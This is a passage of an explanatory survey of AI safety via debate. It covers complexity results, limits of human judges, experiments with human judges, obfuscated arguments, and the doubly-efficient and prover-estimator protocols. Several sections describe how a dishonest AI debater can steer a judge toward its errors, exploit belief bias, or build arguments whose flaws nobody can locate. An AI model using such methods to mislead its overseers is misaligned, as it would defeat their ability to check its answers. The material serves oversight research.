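They expected this example to leave readers uneasy. People may not be good at checking logic in words they don't understand, and a debater might slip in a step that only looks valid. Unformalised concepts such as "reasonable precaution" are harder still, because they lack the fixed rules that a judge can apply to a term like "left adjoint". An argument may also rest on a method of reasoning that the judge doesn't know. If that method is probability theory, for example, the debater must first convince the judge that it is sound, and might fail.

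### People have limits, not growth rates

Polynomial time limits how quickly the work grows with the size of the problem, whereas people have a fixed amount of time, memory and patience. In the discussion of Hubinger's proofs, one commenter said he could solve any satisfiability puzzle with fewer than ten clauses, even though satisfiability is among the hardest problems in NP, but couldn't multiply a trillion numbers together, which is in P. Another noted that sorting is also in P, but no human can sort a list of astronomical length.

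In *The Complexity of Human Computation*, Blum and Vempala (2017) developed a theory of what people can compute in their heads, and they abandoned the distinction between polynomial and exponential time. They compare an exponential task that takes 10^(x/10) steps with a linear task that takes 10(x + 10) steps. At x = 25, the exponential task takes about 316 steps and the linear one takes 350. The exponential task takes longer only when x reaches 26, and they suggest that mental computation may never involve sizes above 25. They also note that a person can find out whether 91 is prime more easily by looking for factors, an exponential-time method, than by running a polynomial-time primality test.

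In Blum and Vempala's model, a person has a large long-term memory that is slow to write to and a short-term memory that holds only two or three items. Someone may be able to carry out each of two procedures but not one after the other, because they can't remember the result of the first while doing the second. Polynomial-time algorithms don't have this problem, since one that calls another still runs in polynomial time. The model assumes someone working without pen and paper. A judge with notes and a computer could do far more, but would still have fixed limits.

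A debate of polynomial length can therefore be far too long for a person to judge. If a debate has n³ statements for a question of n characters, a thousand-character question leads to a billion statements. Reading one per second would take the judge about 32 years.

Irving and colleagues imagine a milder case, a debate of 100 statements before a judge who can follow only three consecutive statements at a time. In theory, debate still reaches PSPACE with such a judge. An amateur can judge a game of Go this way, by checking that each move is legal and then counting the final score. But Irving and colleagues thought that people who saw so little of the debate at once might be weaker judges or make more mistakes.

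### Why not question a single AI?

If the judge can toss coins, one AI system is enough to reach PSPACE, so there seems to be no reason to train an opponent. In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that a randomised polynomial-time judge can settle any question in PSPACE by questioning a single prover that has unlimited computing power and may lie. Theorists write this result as IP = PSPACE, where IP stands for interactive proof.

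A small example shows how the method behind the theorem works. A prover has to convince a judge that the formula "x or y", where x and y are each 0 or 1, is true for three of the four combinations. The judge first turns the logic into arithmetic, replacing "x and y" with xy, and "x or y" with 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y), which simplifies to x + y − xy. Both sides keep only the remainder after dividing by 101, so that the numbers stay small.

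1. The prover adds up the expression for y = 0 and y = 1, and reports that the total is x + 1. The judge checks that the values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 1 and 2, add up to 3.
2. The judge picks a random number from 0 to 100 for x, say 37. The prover now has to justify a total of 38, and reports that the expression at x = 37 is 37 − 36y. The judge checks that the values at y = 0 and y = 1, which are 37 and 1, add up to 38.
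3. The judge picks a random number for y, say 5, and works out both 37 − 36y and the original x + y − xy. They agree, so the judge accepts.

If the prover claims that the number is four, it has to report a false total in the first step, such as 2x + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 4. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false total matches the true one for at most one of the 101 numbers the judge might pick. At 37 it gives 75 instead of 38, and the prover has to defend a second falsehood. The prover gets one more chance in 101 to escape detection when the judge picks y, so it escapes less than 2% of the time in total. The judge can make this chance as small as it likes by using a larger prime. Shamir's theorem extends such checks to formulas with "there exists" and "for all", using another trick to keep the expressions from becoming too complicated.

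Geoffrey Irving, the first author of the debate paper, replies that this method doesn't suit a human judge. In the last step, the judge evaluates "x or y" at 37 and 5, where it has no logical meaning. This is possible only because the whole formula is written out and can be converted into arithmetic, and human judgment doesn't come as a formula. A network engineer can tell you whether a plan is acceptable if the backup works or if it fails, but not if "the backup works" had the value 37. Irving therefore treats the human as an oracle, which others can query without having access to its internal workings.

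The gap between one AI system and two returns when everyone has access to the same random oracle. A single prover then almost certainly can't handle every problem that a machine with polynomial memory and the oracle can solve, but debate can. Alice and Bob choose the values of the variables as before, and H consults the oracle when it checks the formula at the end. The proof doesn't depend on how the oracle arrives at its answers, so it works with any oracle, which means the result relativises. Similarly, one level up, the result for debate with cross-examination relativises, but the theorem about two provers who can't communicate doesn't.

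Irving concludes that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. He calls this a heuristic, partly because he has no exact definition of a result that doesn't relativise. The heuristic applies only when the judge is something like a person. For questions that a known program can check, such as whether a Lean proof is valid, single-prover methods remain an option. The argument also treats the judge as an oracle, which is right by definition, so it covers judges whose reasoning is hidden but not judges who make mistakes.

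### When the judge sees only some of the facts

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) studies a judge who reasons perfectly but has limited patience. In its "feature debate", the world is a long list of features. Each debater reveals N of them, one at a time, and can't lie about them. The judge starts with accurate odds for every possible world and updates them correctly. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief wins.

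If the answer depends on no more than N features, the debate reaches the correct answer, because an honest debater can reveal all of them alone. If it depends on even one more, the result can be as wrong as possible. For example, suppose the question is whether all 20 bolts on a bridge are sound, and they are. The judge thinks each bolt is as likely to be sound as not, and each debater has ten turns. The honest debater reveals ten of the bolts, while the other spends ten turns revealing irrelevant facts about the colour of the paint. The judge then puts the chance that all 20 are sound at 1 in 1,024.

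Other questions can keep the judge undecided or changing sides. If the question is whether the number of faulty bolts is odd, and each is as likely to be faulty as not, the judge stays at 50% until seeing the last bolt. If the judge expects nearly every bolt to be sound but all are faulty, the judge switches confidently from one answer to the other with each new bolt. A dishonest debater can also waste time by revealing a fact that looks damning until the opponent uses a turn to explain it.

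Debates work better when the arguments are independent pieces of evidence. Suppose the odds that a used car is reliable start out even. Three facts in its favour multiply the odds by 8, 4 and 2, and two facts against it divide them by 16 and 2. All five together give odds of 2 to 1 that the car is reliable. Each debater does best by using the strongest fact first, so the result depends on the length of the debate:

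| Facts each side can give | Final odds that the car is reliable |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 2 |
| 2 | 1 to 1 |
| 3 | 2 to 1 |

In the last row, the debater arguing against the car has run out of relevant facts. The error after any number of rounds depends on how much stronger one side's unused evidence is than the other's. If the debaters always give their strongest evidence first, the judge can also tell when the losing side can no longer catch up, and can end the debate early.

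Kovařík and Carey also prove an error bound for features of decreasing importance. Suppose each debater reveals one binary digit of a feature at a time, and each feature's maximum effect on the answer is half that of the one before it. After N rounds, the error is at most L/2^k, where k is √N rounded down and L limits how much the answer can vary overall. After 25 rounds, the error is at most L/32.

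One suggested check on a debate is to reverse the order in which the debaters speak. If this makes a large difference to who wins, the result probably doesn't depend on who is right. Irving and colleagues propose a similar check, asking the judge for an opinion after each statement. If the judge's opinion still swings with every statement near the end, the debate isn't working.

Much of the trouble in feature debates comes from allowing the debaters only to reveal features. In the debate about primes, Alice also makes claims about whole ranges of numbers, and Bob can hold her to them. Kovařík and Carey think such commitments are probably critical to the success of debate, but left them out to keep their model simple.

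### How little the judge has to read

Commitments make the question about odd and even easy. Suppose the debate is about whether a string of a million 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. In a feature debate, one side would have to reveal all million digits. If Alice can make claims, she can instead write "odd" or "even" after each digit to keep a running count. If her final entry is wrong, at least one entry doesn't follow from the one before, and Bob names the place. The judge reads Bob's 20-bit message, the digit at that place, and Alice's entries just before and after it, for a total of 23 bits.

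*Debate is efficient with your time* turns this into a general measure called debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits a judge must read, from the question and the debate together, to be certain of the right verdict when the honest side plays well. For any problem a circuit of s simple logic gates can solve, this number is at most log₂ s + 3. In a debate that meets this bound, Alice writes down the output of every gate, Bob points to one, and the judge checks that gate's output against its two inputs.

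To extend this to PSPACE, Alice and Bob first hold a normal debate. Alice then writes out every step that H would take to judge it, and Bob points to a faulty step. H takes only polynomially many steps, so Bob can identify any of them with a logarithmic number of bits.

The paper also proves the converse. A judge who reads only ℓ bits, and uses each one to decide where to look next, can reach fewer than 2^ℓ places. If ℓ is logarithmic, this number is polynomial, so a debate of polynomial length can contain everything the judge might read, and a table of polynomial size can describe everything the judge might do. The problems that a judge can settle by reading logarithmically many bits are therefore exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE plus a hint of polynomial length. The hint, which here is the table, can depend only on the length of the question.

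If an answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, the judge must read at least 20 bits, because fewer couldn't lead the judge to a million different positions. The paper gives 20 as the approximate number for inputs of this size, however complex the problem, but that is only the minimum. The number of bits its proof guarantees will be enough depends on how much work H has to do. It is about 43 if judging takes n² gates and about 63 if it takes n³. Even 63 bits is very little compared with a debate of a billion statements. A judge who tosses coins and may be wrong a third of the time must still read at least 17 bits when the answer depends on every bit of the input.

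A human judge might not get this saving, because it requires Alice to write out every step of the judge's reasoning. The same requirement rules out the single-prover method for people. *Debate is efficient with your time* leaves open how many bits are necessary when the judge's workings are hidden or when the judge has to consult people about their values. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* treats human judgment as an oracle. It considers computations that a person could judge correctly by answering some number of questions, and shows that a suitable debate can reduce that number to a constant, however many questions the original method needed. The outcome then depends heavily on whether the person answers those few questions correctly.

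### One mistaken belief

Suppose H judges the debate about the primes below 16 and is right about every number except 9, which it thinks is prime. Alice can win by claiming there are seven primes. She can make the same splits as in the earlier debate, and when Bob challenges her down to 9, H rules in her favour. If she says six, Bob can lead the debate to 9 and win. Under optimal play, this one error in 16 numbers makes the debate give the wrong total every time. Skilled debaters make a judge's mistakes more harmful, because whoever would benefit from a mistake can look for it and steer the debate there.

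Irving and colleagues also worried about beliefs that a judge already holds. People tend to rate an argument by whether they believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already accepts, Bob may have to rely on premises that both debaters know to be true but the judge rejects. Irving and colleagues took the PSPACE result as evidence that, above some threshold of judging ability, debate is limited mainly by the debaters, but they did not know whether people are above that threshold.

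They suggest several remedies in case people aren't good judges. Developers could train judges, give more weight to those who reason well, or identify the kinds of questions that people judge badly. They could also take a majority vote, which reduces random errors but makes shared ones worse. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time. But if a common prejudice makes each of them right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time.

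*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), tries to build protection against shared errors into the debate. It assumes that the human is wrong on at most a small fraction, ε, of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Bob may replace the human's answers with his own on any set of questions that makes up at most ε of the total. Alice wins only if her argument still holds after these replacements.

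In the debate about primes, with ε set to 1/16, Bob can overrule H on one number. If Alice claims that there are exactly seven primes, Bob overrules H on 9 and wins. She can still defend the claim that there are between six and eight, because changing one verdict can't take the total out of that range. The range includes the true total, six, because the questions H gets wrong are one of the sets Bob could choose to overrule. Any claim that survives every choice Bob could make also survives the correction of H's mistakes.

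With this protection, Alice can no longer prove some answers, such as whether the number of primes is odd or even, because changing any one verdict would change the answer. A commenter on the post raised a more general version of this problem. Suppose an oracle that knows which computer programs eventually stop replaces the human, and the debate is about one particular program. Only a tiny fraction of the oracle's answers bear on that program, so Bob could overrule all of them.

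The same commenter asked how to measure ε when there is often no independent source of right answers. One reply was that larger teams with more expertise and time could recheck a sample. Another was to increase ε until the debates stop being useful and then reduce it slightly, which the person replying admitted "isn't amazing".

A judge's error rate also depends on which questions are counted. A person may be wrong on only 1% of the questions that people normally ask, but trained debaters may end up asking strange ones that nearly all fall within that 1%. Developers can see which questions the debaters ask, but they may not know the normal range of questions. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* describes a similar problem when AI systems do safety research.

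 According to this 2026 paper, optimisation pressure concentrates an AI system's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

Bob's set of questions would usually be far too large to write down. The post suggests freezing a copy of Bob at the start of the debate, as in cross-examination, and asking it about each question separately. The copy would then need to have worked out its objections in advance, which could be very hard. AISI still lists systematic human error among its open problems and calls it "a major problem for the correctness of debate outputs".

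### How people have done as judges

Irving and colleagues informally tried debate with human judges, using a game about photographs. Two players saw a picture of a cat or a dog and argued about which it was before a judge who couldn't see it. Each player could reveal one pixel. If Alice says that a certain spot is the cat's green eye, Bob might say that it is a blade of grass. Alice can reply that grass would also show green above or below that spot. Irving and colleagues found that lying was extremely difficult once the players knew the game. But judges have no stake in whether a picture shows a cat, and they accept that someone could believe these results and still doubt that debate would work on complex moral questions.

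Later experiments used judges whose existing beliefs could bias them. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used factual claims about COVID-19, a topic on which many people already had strong views. After watching AI systems debate, human judges were right 70.1% of the time, and language-model judges role-playing people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time.

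Two papers from October 2026 differ on how well debate works with human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, about half the judges started with a correct general belief and half with a mistaken one, to separate the effect of the debate from what the judges already thought. As the title indicates, debate helped people correct themselves but didn't help the weaker AI models. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* planted rhetorical strategies in debates with known answers to test whether they gave one side an advantage with human judges, and its conclusion is much less favourable to debate. The two findings are compatible, since someone who can give up a mistaken belief may still fall for a rhetorical trick.

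A judge who knows the AI system's answer may also defer to it. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelance workers 48 questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. The participants saw answers from a 2023 version of GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half of them also received research suggestions from the same model.

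The group with suggestions was right 73% of the time and the group without them 74%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Both would have done about as well by accepting every answer the model gave. After their research, participants were on average more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose more when it was right. Many treated a failure to find contrary evidence as support for the answer. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Experts thought that only 39% of the suggestions for wrong answers were likely to help a non-expert find the right one.

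This experiment didn't test a debate with several turns, but Recchia and colleagues ran a preliminary study in which 192 people answered four questions each, and half of them saw one AI-written argument for each answer. That half was right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for people who only chatted with the model and 75% for the model alone. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using an oversight method did better than judges who only heard a leading model argue for its own answer.

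Many earlier experiments that favoured debate compared it with a lone AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time. They also often gave the debaters a passage that the judge couldn't see. As *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes, debate can help such a judge by bringing out evidence from the hidden passage, and its advantage over a lone adviser was smaller in tests on mathematics, coding and logic. In those subjects the judge may have all the relevant information and still be unable to follow the argument.

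## What does the result assume about optimal play?

Theorem 1 assumes that both debaters make the best possible move at every turn. Even a perfect judge can't correct for a debater who doesn't. In the debate about the primes below 16, Alice falsely claimed that there were seven, and in every round one of her two counts was right and the other wrong. If Bob had challenged her correct count of four primes from 0 to 7, Alice could have defended the truth down to a single number, and a perfect judge would have ruled for her. If Bob picks a half at random each round, he wins one debate in 16 with four rounds, and about one in a trillion with 40.

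A witness doesn't depend on anyone's skill in this way. In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, the post with the first HCH proofs, Hubinger remarks that without optimal play, debate reaches only NP if it is limited to problems whose answers a polynomial-time human can verify. Hubinger credits this observation to Irving and colleagues. One reader couldn't find it in their paper and guessed that Hubinger meant ordinary checking of a proposed answer, which the paper does place in NP. Hubinger agreed.

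The remark is right all the same, because a transcript that proved its point however badly the debaters played would itself be a witness.

Another reader objected that optimal debaters would solve problems outside P (assuming that P and PSPACE differ), and that nobody can build a machine that does that. On this view, a proof that optimal debaters would be honest doesn't cover the debaters people will actually build. Hubinger accepted that arguments about optimal play don't automatically carry over to real models. He didn't think this ruled out the proposals, but he thought someone had to find guarantees that hold when play isn't optimal.

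### Close to optimal play

Irving and colleagues' central claim is that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Theorem 1 assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always finds a refutation if there is one. They write that for real debaters the claim is an empirical matter and may hold in some settings but not others.

They hope that debaters who play nearly optimally will still try to be honest and will only miss an argument now and then, but they admit that this is "far from a solid argument". Whether debaters do so depends largely on the judge's instructions, especially on how much the judge values hearing a better argument compared with seeing a flaw exposed. Even if nearly optimal play is honest, training still has to produce it.

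Training might instead cycle. Both agents learn to point out lies as they learn to be honest. Once neither of them lies, they forget how to point out lies, and one of them goes back to lying and wins for a while. Developers can sometimes break such a cycle by making each agent play opponents from earlier stages of its training. The first version of AlphaGo trained this way, and later versions managed without it. But Irving and colleagues knew of no theory that explains why self-play should converge to optimal play.

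The two debaters also need to be about equally strong, or the stronger one may tell lies that the other can't refute. Two copies of the same model are equally strong, although speaking first could still be an advantage. In Go, the second player gets 6.5 extra points to compensate for moving second, and a judge could do something similar by scoring debates on a scale. When only winning counts, a debater who is behind benefits from gambling, as a losing Go player does by starting a large fight, and in a debate the gamble may be a lie. Rewarding debaters by score instead would give them less reason to gamble if such gambles lower their average score.

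Irving and colleagues also suggest showing each debater the other's internal activations from earlier turns. Bob could then easily discover that Alice was lying on purpose, but he would still have to refute the lie in front of the judge.

### A thousand heads in a row

The midpoint method that settled the tripling example fails when the steps are random. Suppose a counter starts at zero and moves up one for heads and down one for tails over 1,000 fair coin tosses. It will almost always finish within about 100 of zero. Alice claims that it finishes at 1,000. She says it was at 500 after 500 tosses, Bob challenges one of the two halves, and they keep halving until they reach a single toss, which she says came up heads. The judge can't object to that, because half of all tosses come up heads, even though the chance of her whole sequence is about one in 10³⁰¹.

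The PSPACE result applies again if the tosses are fixed in advance by including a seed in the question. The seed is a short string from which a known rule generates every toss. This makes the process deterministic, so there is one right answer about toss 731.

In practice, this makes honest debate much harder. Bob may understand coin tosses perfectly and know that the counter ends up near zero, but now he has to know its exact value after 500 tosses with this particular seed. In a chaotic process, where tiny differences grow quickly, a rough idea of what usually happens isn't enough. Irving and colleagues thought that real agents probably couldn't learn to play this version.

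They considered two other solutions. Bob could point to a statistic that looks wrong, such as the number of heads, but they doubted that every misleading sequence has one. He could also produce a second plausible sequence that ends differently, to show that one sequence isn't conclusive. But a dishonest debater could do the same against a typical sequence. They left the problem open in 2018.

### A flaw that neither side can find

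A liar may not know where the flaw in their own argument is. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that people could construct such arguments on purpose, and called this difficulty the obfuscated argument problem.

For example, if 91 were prime, dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is 64, so 91 isn't prime, although this test doesn't reveal its factors. Alice claims that 91 is prime anyway. Any factorisation would have to include a number below 10, so she splits her claim into two parts: 91 has no factor from 2 to 5, and it has none from 6 to 9. Bob knows that one part is false, and he finds by division that it is the second, because 7 × 13 = 91.

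If the number is RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes, instead of 91, Bob can still show quickly that it isn't prime. But nobody knows a fast way to factor numbers like this, and if Bob could always tell which of Alice's ranges contained a factor, he could use that to factor RSA-2048. So he has to guess, and he almost certainly ends up disputing a number that really isn't a factor. Alice then wins, even though she doesn't know where the factors are either.

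Bob's case rests on a proof that his test works, and Alice can object to that proof the same way Bob objects to her argument, by saying that some step is wrong but she can't tell which. A step sampled from either argument looks fine, so sampling doesn't show the judge that Bob's test is more trustworthy than Alice's ranges, even though it would be natural to trust the test. Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this particular example to cause trouble, because a judge might see that an error in the proof would be much easier to find than a factor.

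They give a second construction that works for any false claim F. Alice picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as not, and argues:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these is false. The first is false if A is false, and the second is false if A is true, because F is false. Alice can defend each claim in the same way with a new statement, which gives four claims. Again exactly one is false, and each is equally likely to be that one. After 20 rounds of splitting there are about a million claims, and Bob can say only that each has about a one-in-a-million chance of being false.

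Barnes and Christiano believed they could build arguments like this for all the physics questions in their experiments, including the iceberg puzzle. To build one, a debater picks a subclaim that sounds like something an honest debater would say, is probably true if the answer is right, and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. Honest arguments weren't noticeably shorter, since two that they sketched had around 30 steps each with less than half of the argument filled in. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident to rule for the honest side on a single step, which they thought was probably too much to ask.

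Researchers already knew that optimal play could be computationally infeasible. The new finding was that human debaters could so often make it infeasible, using arguments that a judge couldn't easily tell from honest ones.

The complexity results are much weaker if the debaters are limited to polynomial time. In that case, Barnes and Christiano write, "we can only trust conclusions in MA". MA is the version of NP in which the checker can toss coins and is allowed a small chance of error. The judge can trust an argument only if picking steps at random would turn up a flaw whenever the argument is wrong. The argument must therefore be short enough to search, or robust enough to stay correct unless it contains many flaws. The exponentially large arguments behind the PSPACE and NEXP results generally meet neither condition.

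They thought that many important decisions have no argument of either kind. After years of experience, an expert may be justified in being 90% sure of something, even if they can't write down steps that a layperson could verify. Amplification has the same weakness. According to a comment replying to a question about it, a model may split a problem into questions it can't answer, and nobody can always tell such a split from a good one without unpacking the whole tree.

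### Writing out every step

One repair is to expand every step. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras, considers a program of T steps, some of which require a human judgment. As in the earlier debate about odd and even digits, Alice writes out every step and the judge checks only the one Bob disputes, asking a human at most one question. "Doubly-efficient" means that both the judge's work and the honest debater's work are limited.

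In the version with cross-examination, the theorem gives these limits, where l is the length of a question to the human:

- the honest debater needs O(T log T) time
- the judge needs O(l log T) time
- the number of human judgments is a constant, however large T is

For a program of a million steps, T log T is about 20 million. Unlimited time won't help the opponent. If Alice is honest, there is no wrong step for Bob to find. If she lies, at least one written step is wrong, and Bob can find it by checking them all, because no step contains a hidden tree of further steps.

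The paper also handles random steps, including the thousand tosses. At each step, Alice states only the probability that the next bit is a 1. Two copies of the debaters then each supply a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. The next bit is 1 if the fractional part of the sum is no larger than Alice's probability. For example, if she gives a probability of 0.5 and the numbers are 0.62 and 0.75, the sum is 1.37, its fractional part is 0.37, and the toss is heads. The outcome is random as long as one of the numbers is, so Alice can no longer choose heads every time.

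Bob can stop the debate whenever he thinks Alice has given a wrong probability. In the paper's example, a researcher asks for a review of whether caffeine helps college students learn, and wants it to exclude any study with a clear methodological flaw. Alice excludes one study and estimates a 75% chance that a person would call it flawed. If Bob objects, human raters look at only that study. Alice wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to 75%.

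Errors too small for the raters to detect could still add up, so the theorem limits how sensitive the program can be to them. A program is K-Lipschitz if changing every human response probability by at most δ changes the probability of the final answer by less than about Kδ. Suppose a program approves a contract only if all 1,000 clauses pass. Lowering each clause's chance of passing from 100% to 99.9% lowers the contract's chance from 100% to 37%, so K is at least 630. A program that instead reports the verdict on one randomly chosen clause has a K of about 1.

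For a K-Lipschitz program, the honest debater needs O(K²T log T) time and the judge needs O(K²) human judgments. The honest debater wins at least three-fifths of the time, and taking the majority result of repeated debates raises this rate. K can be as large as roughly T, and the protocol saves human effort only when K grows more slowly than √T. Even with K = 1, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million samples of human judgment on the disputed step. These constants were chosen to make the proof work, and a version of the proof in Lean uses different ones, but a developer would need far smaller numbers.

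The protocols cover problems that a program with access to human judgments can solve in polynomial time. If someone supplies the debaters with a witness, they also cover the human-judgment versions of NP and MA, meaning problems whose solutions a person could verify by reading a polynomially long argument. As far as anyone knows, they don't cover the rest of PSPACE. For example, counting the primes of up to 400 bits took 400 rounds with unlimited debaters, but Alice would now have to write out about 10⁶⁰ steps of the counting algorithm.

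Polynomial length can also be too long. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers an AI that solves a problem by heuristics no human can judge. A human-readable version of the same computation might be only polynomially longer, but if the length is squared, Alice has to write a trillion steps instead of a million. She could save work by writing out the short version and expanding only the step that Bob disputes. But then the obfuscation problem returns, because Bob may know that some step is wrong without knowing which one.

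The same post explores a way for Bob to test whether Alice is bluffing. He multiplies two primes he chose and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain range. He knows the answer, so he can catch her if she only pretends to know. This works only if Bob can make up problems that look like the ones in the debate and that he has already solved. For some problems based on cryptographic hash functions, which scramble their input, making up a solved example is as hard as solving one. A reader pointed out that Alice could answer "I don't know" to Bob's problem. That would count against her only if his problem were known to be about as hard as the one in the debate, and the reply conceded that nobody had a useful way to formalise this.

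### Betting on the steps

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) makes Bob's job easier by no longer requiring him to say which step is wrong. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. Alice chooses a subclaim to expand and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low. Bob then estimates the parts of that subclaim. Alice gains if these new estimates imply that his earlier estimate should shift in the direction she predicted, and loses if they imply the opposite. In the last round, a human judgment replaces Bob's next estimate.

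Suppose Alice claims that a hard-to-factor number is prime, and splits the possible smaller factors into ten ranges. Bob knows that exactly one range contains a factor but not which, so he gives each claim of "no factor here" a 90% chance. Alice picks a range, says that 90% is too low, and the claim is then settled. Nine times out of ten she is right and gains 0.1, and the tenth time she loses 0.9, so on average she gains nothing. She could profit by betting against the false claim, but only if she knew which it was, in which case the flaw wouldn't be hidden from her.

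The main theorem compares an honest Alice's payoff with a dishonest one's. Let d be the number of levels in the argument and ρ a measure of how fragile it is. If Alice knows the answer to every subclaim, then against any Bob, however powerful,

Alice's expected payoff ≥ 1/ρᵈ⁺¹

In the other direction, for any strategy Alice uses there is a Bob, with somewhat more computing power than hers, for whom

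Alice's average payoff ≤ (the share of questions she gets right)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η

where η is an error term that a bigger Bob can make smaller. An Alice who is right 80% of the time can therefore earn at most 80% of the honest minimum, plus η.

An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-answer has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρε of changing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with drug trials. Suppose eight of twelve studies find that a drug works, and Alice claims that a majority do. A dishonest Bob can deny this by saying that two of the eight are wrong but he doesn't know which. On his account, each of the eight has a one-in-four chance of being wrong and the majority is certain to disappear, so ρ is 4. Bob's estimate is 25 percentage points off for each of the eight, and Alice can have him penalized for any of them.

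Suppose that Alice's conclusion depends on twelve steps all being correct. Bob can deny the conclusion by claiming that one step is wrong without identifying it, which puts his estimate for each step off by only about 8 percentage points. Here ρ is 12. Stability limits how large an error Bob can build from small ones. The protocol also multiplies the stakes by ρ in each round, so Alice gains more when Bob finally contradicts himself than she lost in earlier rounds.

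Stability also affects how many debates training needs. In ordinary recursive debate with d levels, a Bob who challenges one of q subclaims at random finds a single hidden flaw about once in qᵈ debates. Prover-estimator debate needs about ρᵈ debates to produce a useful signal. With twelve subclaims and five levels, ordinary recursive debate needs about 250,000 debates, while prover-estimator debate needs about 1,000 for arguments like the drug example. But if every step has to hold, ρ equals q and the two methods need about the same number. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean instead, and use betting for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

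The bound on Bob's size contains the factor 2³ᑫ because he needs a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims, not just for each subclaim. With twelve subclaims this factor is about 69 billion, so the theorem treats q as a small constant. The bound also grows as η shrinks, and η must be small compared with the honest payoff, which shrinks with every level.

The proof that a suitable Bob exists starts with a Bob who considers every combination equally likely. It then adjusts his probabilities to remove a difference from the truth that Alice could detect, and repeats this until she can't detect any. This takes few enough adjustments that the final Bob is reasonably small. Nobody can carry out this procedure in practice, because each adjustment uses the true answers, which take exponential computation to find. Training would have to reach a similar Bob some other way.

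When a correct argument is unstable, an honest Alice may be unable to win with it, but an honest Bob can still stop a dishonest Alice from profiting. The protocol therefore rejects some true claims without rewarding false ones. Alice can make an argument more stable by offering several independent pieces of evidence for each claim and taking a vote. If the evidence isn't independent, the protocol can end up rewarding false claims, and it doesn't check for independence.

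The guarantee applies to average payoffs, so the judge may still get individual debates wrong. A second theorem concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob then plays his best response. For a chosen error level ε, if nearly all the arguments are stable and Alice nearly always knows the answers, she answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly at any approximate equilibrium of this kind. To imitate this order of play, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice.

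The result covers problems for which both "yes" and "no" answers have proofs that a polynomial-time program could check with human judgments. Without the human judgments, this class would be the intersection of NP and coNP, which most theorists expect to be much smaller than PSPACE. Doubly-efficient debate already covers the human-judgment version of NP when the debaters have a witness, so prover-estimator debate doesn't handle a broader complexity class, although *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes it as doing so. The advantage of prover-estimator debate is that Alice and Bob no longer have to write out the whole argument, which matters when the argument is polynomially long but still far too long to produce.

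### Without an equal opponent

Both repairs still need a second AI that can compete with the first. *How to Avoid Debate* drops this requirement for programs whose final answer survives a small fraction of wrong human judgments. To change the answer, a lying AI has to falsify more than that fraction of the judgments, so the judge can catch it with random spot checks. If the program tolerates errors in 1% of the judgments, 500 random checks would miss a successful lie less than 1% of the time. The difficult part, which takes up most of the construction, is preventing the AI from changing the questions once it knows which ones the judge will check.

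This doesn't work for every program, just as a single prover can't settle all of PSPACE when everyone consults a random oracle. If the result depends on every one of a million human judgments, the judge has to check them all. A debate can settle such a case with one check if Bob finds the error.

None of these theorems shows that ordinary training will find the strategies they describe. In May 2025, a month before prover-estimator debate appeared, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* listed "exploration guarantees" among the things debate still needed, alongside a solution to obfuscated arguments. Such guarantees would give developers reason to believe that training had tried enough strategies to find the good ones. The first researchers to train language models end to end with prover-estimator debate used long multiple-choice reasoning problems with known answers, and the training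 failed. They concluded that larger models alone wouldn't fix this, because the theory describes players at equilibrium and gradient-based training doesn't behave like them.

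## What did the complexity readings add, and how literally should they be taken?

Theorem 1 describes perfect debaters and a perfect judge, which do not exist in practice. We can see what the theorem contributed to the design of real training methods by comparing it with Christiano's posts from 2014 to 2017, which had already made large claims about how much weak supervision could achieve.

### Compared with the early posts

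In 2016 Christiano ranked policies by how happy people would be with them, but that ranking breaks down when one policy is better at law and another at chemistry. Irving and colleagues rank kinds of supervision instead. Their scale starts at P, with tasks that a person can demonstrate, and rises with each extra round of criticism the person needs. Each level includes the ones below it, so the order is clear, but nobody knows where most real tasks belong on the scale. For example, a person judging a plan for securing a computer network might need two rounds of criticism or fifty.

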